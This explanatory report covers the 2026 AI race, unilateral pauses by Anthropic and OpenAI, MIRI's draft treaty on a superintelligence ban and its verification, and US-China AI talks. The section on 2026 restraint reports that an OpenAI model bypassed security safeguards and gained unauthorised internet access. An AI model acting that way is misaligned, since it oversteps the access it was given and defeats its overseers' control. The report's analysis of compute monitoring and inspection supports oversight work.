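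People also disagree about what a rival would do if it won the race and the world survived. Grace describes friends who think racing is worthwhile even if it will probably kill everyone, because if people do survive, a foreign government that won might impose worse values on them. She replies that any group of people with advanced AI to help them would probably have a similar chance of creating a good world.

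Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the AI race because he believed it would happen without him, according to Scher and colleagues. Any one developer may be right to believe this, but the race wouldn't happen if all of them stayed out. If every company takes part only because the others do, they would all stop once each was sure the others would too.

### How long would a lead last?

A country that pauses keeps its lead for a while. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up if the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere. A single company that pauses has less time. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that the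 leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

A leader with a six-month lead can stop for six months or work at half speed for a year before its rival draws level. Either way, it gives up six months of progress. Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. If these estimates are right, the United States could not get that much time by acting alone. He therefore wants to lengthen the lead as well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment for China, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

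Catching up is also easier than going further. Chinese developers could still learn from American models released before a pause, so they might reach the American level about as quickly as they would have anyway. After that, they would have nobody ahead of them to copy, and if ChinaTalk is right about how much they rely on American help, their progress would slow. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the worry is that China would go on to advance the frontier a long way by itself.

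The growing use of AI in AI research makes falling behind more dangerous. Amodei says this has drastically sped up progress since about summer 2026. If each model shortens the time needed to build the next one, a rival that catches up could quickly pull ahead, and a six-month pause might set the leader back by much more than six months.

### What companies gave up in 2026

AI companies made some attempts at unilateral restraint in 2026, though the Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had already weakened or dropped pledges to pause. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared an apparent lull in AI development to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to do this.

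In September, OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). OpenAI later said that the pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). OpenAI has not published a figure for the cost.

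Amodei published his call for a slowdown the same month. He wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company with much the same access as employees. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments to seek wider coordination, including with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise, and that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the proposal.

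Altman's promise is some evidence against the perversity argument, because Anthropic's main rival copied its restraint instead of exploiting it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says it has often happened before. He writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in the practice. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work, and thezvi says the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised.

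Governments did not join in. President Trump refused to slow down, and Alberto quotes Global Times as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development" and keep China out of global AI governance. Amodei's support for chip controls made this reaction more likely, since he was asking China to cooperate while trying to keep it behind.

In *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, Kahn (2026) reports that in November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to coordinate a slowdown. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower number is better. At a perplexity of 10, a model is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Companies could agree not to go below a certain level until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough. They would have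 to test their models on the same text, because some text is much easier to predict. OpenAI has decided to publish its own progress on this measure, even though the figures are commercially sensitive.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It would start in January instead of November, to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees too, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But smaller experiments are continuing,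 which will make up for some of the delay.

A six-week delay is about half of a three-month lead, so it could be a real sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that people outside Anthropic cannot check the delay, because they did not see the original date and will not see when training starts. But the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement could have legal consequences. So there probably was a delay, though only Anthropic can say whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November.

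Anthropic may also have gained from the delay. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it on serving paying customers. Training and research took up much of the rest, so slowing them could raise short-term profits. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, eleven days after they began trading. But the stock was joining major share indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

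Earlier in the year, Anthropic held back its Mythos model for longer, from February to June. Amodei said the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. This is his own estimate, but a company that holds back alone should lose ground if the perversity argument is right. The argument would have much stronger support if a less careful company had used those months to overtake Anthropic and had then caused harm.

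It is too early to look for such effects from the November delay. A model whose training starts in January will not be ready for months, and companies were still releasing models they had trained earlier. Anthropic released two on 9 November, and thezvi's *AI #196* lists new ones from OpenAI and Google that month. Even if a rival is ahead by the middle of 2027, it might have got there through better research or more chips.

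Both companies now want rules that bind their rivals too. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, longer than the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. OpenAI says shared standards are essential to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage (Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). American rules could protect cautious companies from American rivals but not from Chinese ones. A report summarised by Fudan University in Shanghai concludes that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making the world safer. It proposes that laboratories in several countries pause at the same time, provided each can verify what the others are doing.

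## Could rival states hold each other to limits on AI?

A joint pause by several countries would last only while each could check that the others had stopped. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty intended to solve this problem. It is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do so safely. The MIRI team thinks this could take decades and accepts that governments don't yet have the political will to sign.

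### The MIRI draft agreement

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body would coordinate the inspections, but Washington and Beijing could also use their own intelligence services to check on each other. Scher and colleagues expect that the two together could persuade nearly every other country to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by threatening sanctions.

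The draft sets two limits on training. The table shows roughly what they mean in practice, assuming as before that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Compute used to train a model (FLOP) | Rule | Cost of renting the chips | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Up to $14,000 | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | $14,000 to $1.4 million | 18 days to 5 years |
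| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Over $1.4 million | Over 5 years |

Training GPT-4 took about 21 times as much compute as the ban would allow, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. People could keep using existing models under the ban.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need five years to reach the upper limit, where the ban applies, but less than three weeks to reach the lower one, where approval is required. This rule would therefore do much more to enforce the ban than the approval requirement.

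The draft also forbids research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, but it allows work on specific applications such as self-driving cars. Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. Those means could include sabotage or even military force.

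Members would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods worked. Governments might add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would delay useful technology, hurt financial markets and require the United States to give up its lead.

### Counting the chips

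Inspectors would start with the factories, because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips and know how many they have sold. Inspectors could compare those sales figures with what owners declare and investigate any gap, such as the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not account for at Megaspeed in Singapore. Chips already sold are harder to find. The draft relies on police and intelligence agencies to trace them through sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use, informants and inspections at short notice.

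Large AI training sites are easy to notice. Repeating GPT-5's training in 100 days would take about 19,000 H100 chips, which would use some 20 megawatts, as much as a small town. Satellites can photograph the power lines and cooling equipment that such a site needs, and arms control treaties since the 1970s have let each side monitor the other this way and forbidden interference. But satellite images cannot show what the computers in a building are doing, and small sites are harder to detect, since 16 chips use only about as much power as two electric cars charging at home.

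Inspectors would probably miss some secret groups of chips. A government would need only about 290 H100s to break the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 100 days, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took over 2,000 times that many to China in two years. But a model trained on 290 chips would be far behind the best models of 2026. The limit is so low that someone could exceed it many times over before approaching the frontier, which gives inspectors a margin. Better algorithms would shrink that margin every year.

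American export controls make AI chips harder to count, because Chinese companies that own smuggled chips have good reason to hide them. An agreement would probably have to promise that owners could keep any chips they declared.

Inspectors would also have to check whether declared chips were training a new model or only running an existing one. At first, they would need continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues want engineers to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips that could do more of this checking, which would reduce inspections and the exposure of commercial secrets.

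### Which methods are ready?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Scher (2026), who also co-wrote the draft, examines 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research or make violations less likely. Several would also help to enforce the limits on training. Scher considers whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work fairly easy to introduce, but thinks methods of checking what chips are doing need much more development. The table compares the main methods, using rough judgements based on existing practice where Scher gives no rating.

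| Method | Could it start now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Somebody has to come forward |
| Spying, satellites and records of power use | Yes | Small sites look ordinary |
| Interviews with researchers and officials | Yes | People can lie |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Largely | Misses chips already sold |
| Inspections at short notice | Yes, if states consent | Inspectors must know where to look |
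| Inspectors based at AI companies | Yes, if states consent | Covers only known companies |
| Automated checks of a company's code | Partly | Inspectors must confirm that they saw all of it |
| Telling training from inference on declared chips | Only with inspectors on site | Reliable automatic methods need development |
| Proving what data a model learned from | No | Needs more research |

Most of the methods that are ready have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The SEC, the American financial regulator, gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests also offering asylum to people who expose a secret project and to their families.

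Asylum might matter more than money to potential informants in a dictatorship. The Soviet biological weapons programme went about 17 years without a defector who could describe it, and a secret AI project could be much smaller. But perhaps only tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance frontier AI, which would make secret recruitment easier to notice.

### Why research is the hardest part

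Researchers can often test a new idea for training models without a large data centre. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that fewer than eight H100 chips would have been enough to work out about half of the methods used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every group of chips that small. The draft agreement would not require their owners to accept monitoring anyway, since it exempts groups of up to 16 H100s.

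But many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, and some of the most important methods bring their full benefit only in large training runs. A secret group running small experiments might therefore make a discovery without being able to tell whether it mattered. Inspectors could make it harder to test or use the discovery on monitored chips by reviewing the code of every training run for methods that nobody had used before the ban. The group would then have to build a large secret data centre to exploit its discovery, which would be easier to find than a small experiment.

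A ban would also drive away many researchers and investors whom inspectors would never have caught. Scher guesses that worldwide effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative.

If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would come within the 10²⁴ limit in about four years. If progress were exactly proportional to research effort, cutting that effort to 10% of its former level would stretch this to about 42 years. The true relationship is unlikely to be so simple. Progress might slow less than this if the least productive researchers left first, or if a government paid the best ones to stay. But those who remained would also lose the large experiments and open discussion that had helped them, which could slow progress further.

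AI systems that can do the research would undermine this estimate. Anyone with a capable model and enough unmonitored chips could then work without human experts, so inspectors would have nobody to interview and no informants. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem, and an even harder one if such systems exist before an agreement begins. Inspectors could scan everything that models on declared chips read and write, which people would object to less than surveillance of human researchers, but this would miss models running on hidden chips.

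The draft says that once a model can do much of the work of AI development, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them. It said in 2025 that its plan would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. If Amodei is right about how much AI now speeds up AI research, the plan may already need stricter controls on inference than the draft favored.

Scher, who helped write the draft, remains uncertain how well countries could verify a research ban. He presumably wants the draft to work, so his doubts are more persuasive than his confidence.

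### What if a state cheats or refuses inspectors?

An agreement can be useful even if inspectors miss some violations. In Grace's game, a player who expects the other to build will often build too, even at considerable risk. Inspections can prevent this if they convince each government that its rival isn't close to a decisive lead. A few hundred hidden chips might not matter much, but a hidden site with 50,000 might end the agreement, because the other side would want to restart its own programme.

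The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Governments may be reluctant to accuse one another formally, or may fear a demand in return. They could be just as reluctant to use the inspection powers in an AI agreement, even if those powers were excellent on paper.

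A government could also expel the inspectors and start training on chips it had previously declared. With 100,000 H100s, it would need about 19 days to perform as many calculations as went into GPT-5. Other countries would have little time to respond unless the dangerous system needed far more compute. A system that needed 100 times as much would take over five years on the same chips.

Scher and colleagues considered dismantling AI chips and the factories that make them, so that a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people could no longer use existing AI models. They hope that strong inspections and a real willingness to punish violators would be enough, but nobody has shown that the United States or China would accept punishment by the other. Even North Korea, which was far weaker than either, tested a bomb 14 years after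 inspectors found evidence that it was cheating.

Some critics would prefer to pause only once AI is clearly dangerous. Scher and colleagues reply that developers can't reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so the pause might begin only after someone had trained such a model. This is a good reason to prepare early, but it doesn't show where the limit should be.

### Would a long pause require a police state?

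Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, wrote in 2023 that an indefinite pause would probably need "a worldwide police state" or else fail eventually.

He would accept a police state as the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he finds the arguments for expecting one too abstract. He objects because he fears that a government would eventually have to watch every home computer.

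Jeffrey Heninger replies in his AI Impacts essay by imagining someone in 1978 who learns that American companies will start almost no new nuclear power plants for the next 45 years. That person might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a tyrannical world government. Instead, regulators made the plants too expensive, and the rest of society carried on as before. Heninger thinks ordinary regulation could stall AI in the same way. He adds that moving abroad doesn't always put people beyond the law. American prosecutors tried the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried even though he had moved his business to the Bahamas.

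Heninger thinks his examples, mostly pauses of about 50 years, are useful evidence about a pause of 100 years, but he concedes that there is much less evidence about one of 1,000. Matthew Barnett accepts that existing institutions might sustain a pause for 50 years. For a longer pause, Heninger argues that any institution has to persuade each new generation to keep it, and that a police state would find this no easier than an ordinary regulator.

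The two men therefore disagree mainly about a permanent ban. The pause in the MIRI draft would have to last decades, not centuries, if researchers can solve alignment in that time. If they can't, governments would have to choose between ending the pause and enforcing it more harshly as the necessary hardware became cheaper. Scher and colleagues share the fear about home computers, saying it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them all and that trying would be morally undesirable. They want to restrict research largely so that governments never face that choice.

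Their plan would still be more intrusive than the regulation of nuclear power. The measures Scher lists include monitoring software on researchers' work computers, secure workplaces that ban personal phones, and sting operations. He warns that a government could use such powers for political repression. If the measures applied to some tens of thousands of specialists, they would fall well short of a police state, but officials might be tempted to widen the definition of a specialist. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, the first superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. This reply is strong only for readers who expect someone to build a superintelligence that its owners can control.

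### Where American and Chinese talks stand

The two governments are discussing much smaller steps. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Xi and President Trump agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said at the time that he wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a goal both governments share.

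In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The next exchange was due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

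The announcement did not settle when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal, as the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act would require this in the United States, but Congress has not passed it. Triolo expects that the channel might be used if, for example, an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows.

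Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

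Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved. The agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Checking would be very difficult because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or simply approved it.

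Trump's position is unclear. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he said both he and Xi wanted regulations. He may want national rules without international ones. China says it wants the United Nations to take the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, so the two governments also disagree about where any wider agreement should come from.

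The talks could still be a step towards a stronger agreement. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their full agreement in stages, starting with openness and trust-building measures such as an incident channel. Bessent also expects the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, wants them to go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Any limit would need a definition of a dangerous model, and common tests would help to provide one.

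Neither government has publicly offered to train smaller models or let the other inspect its data centres. The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
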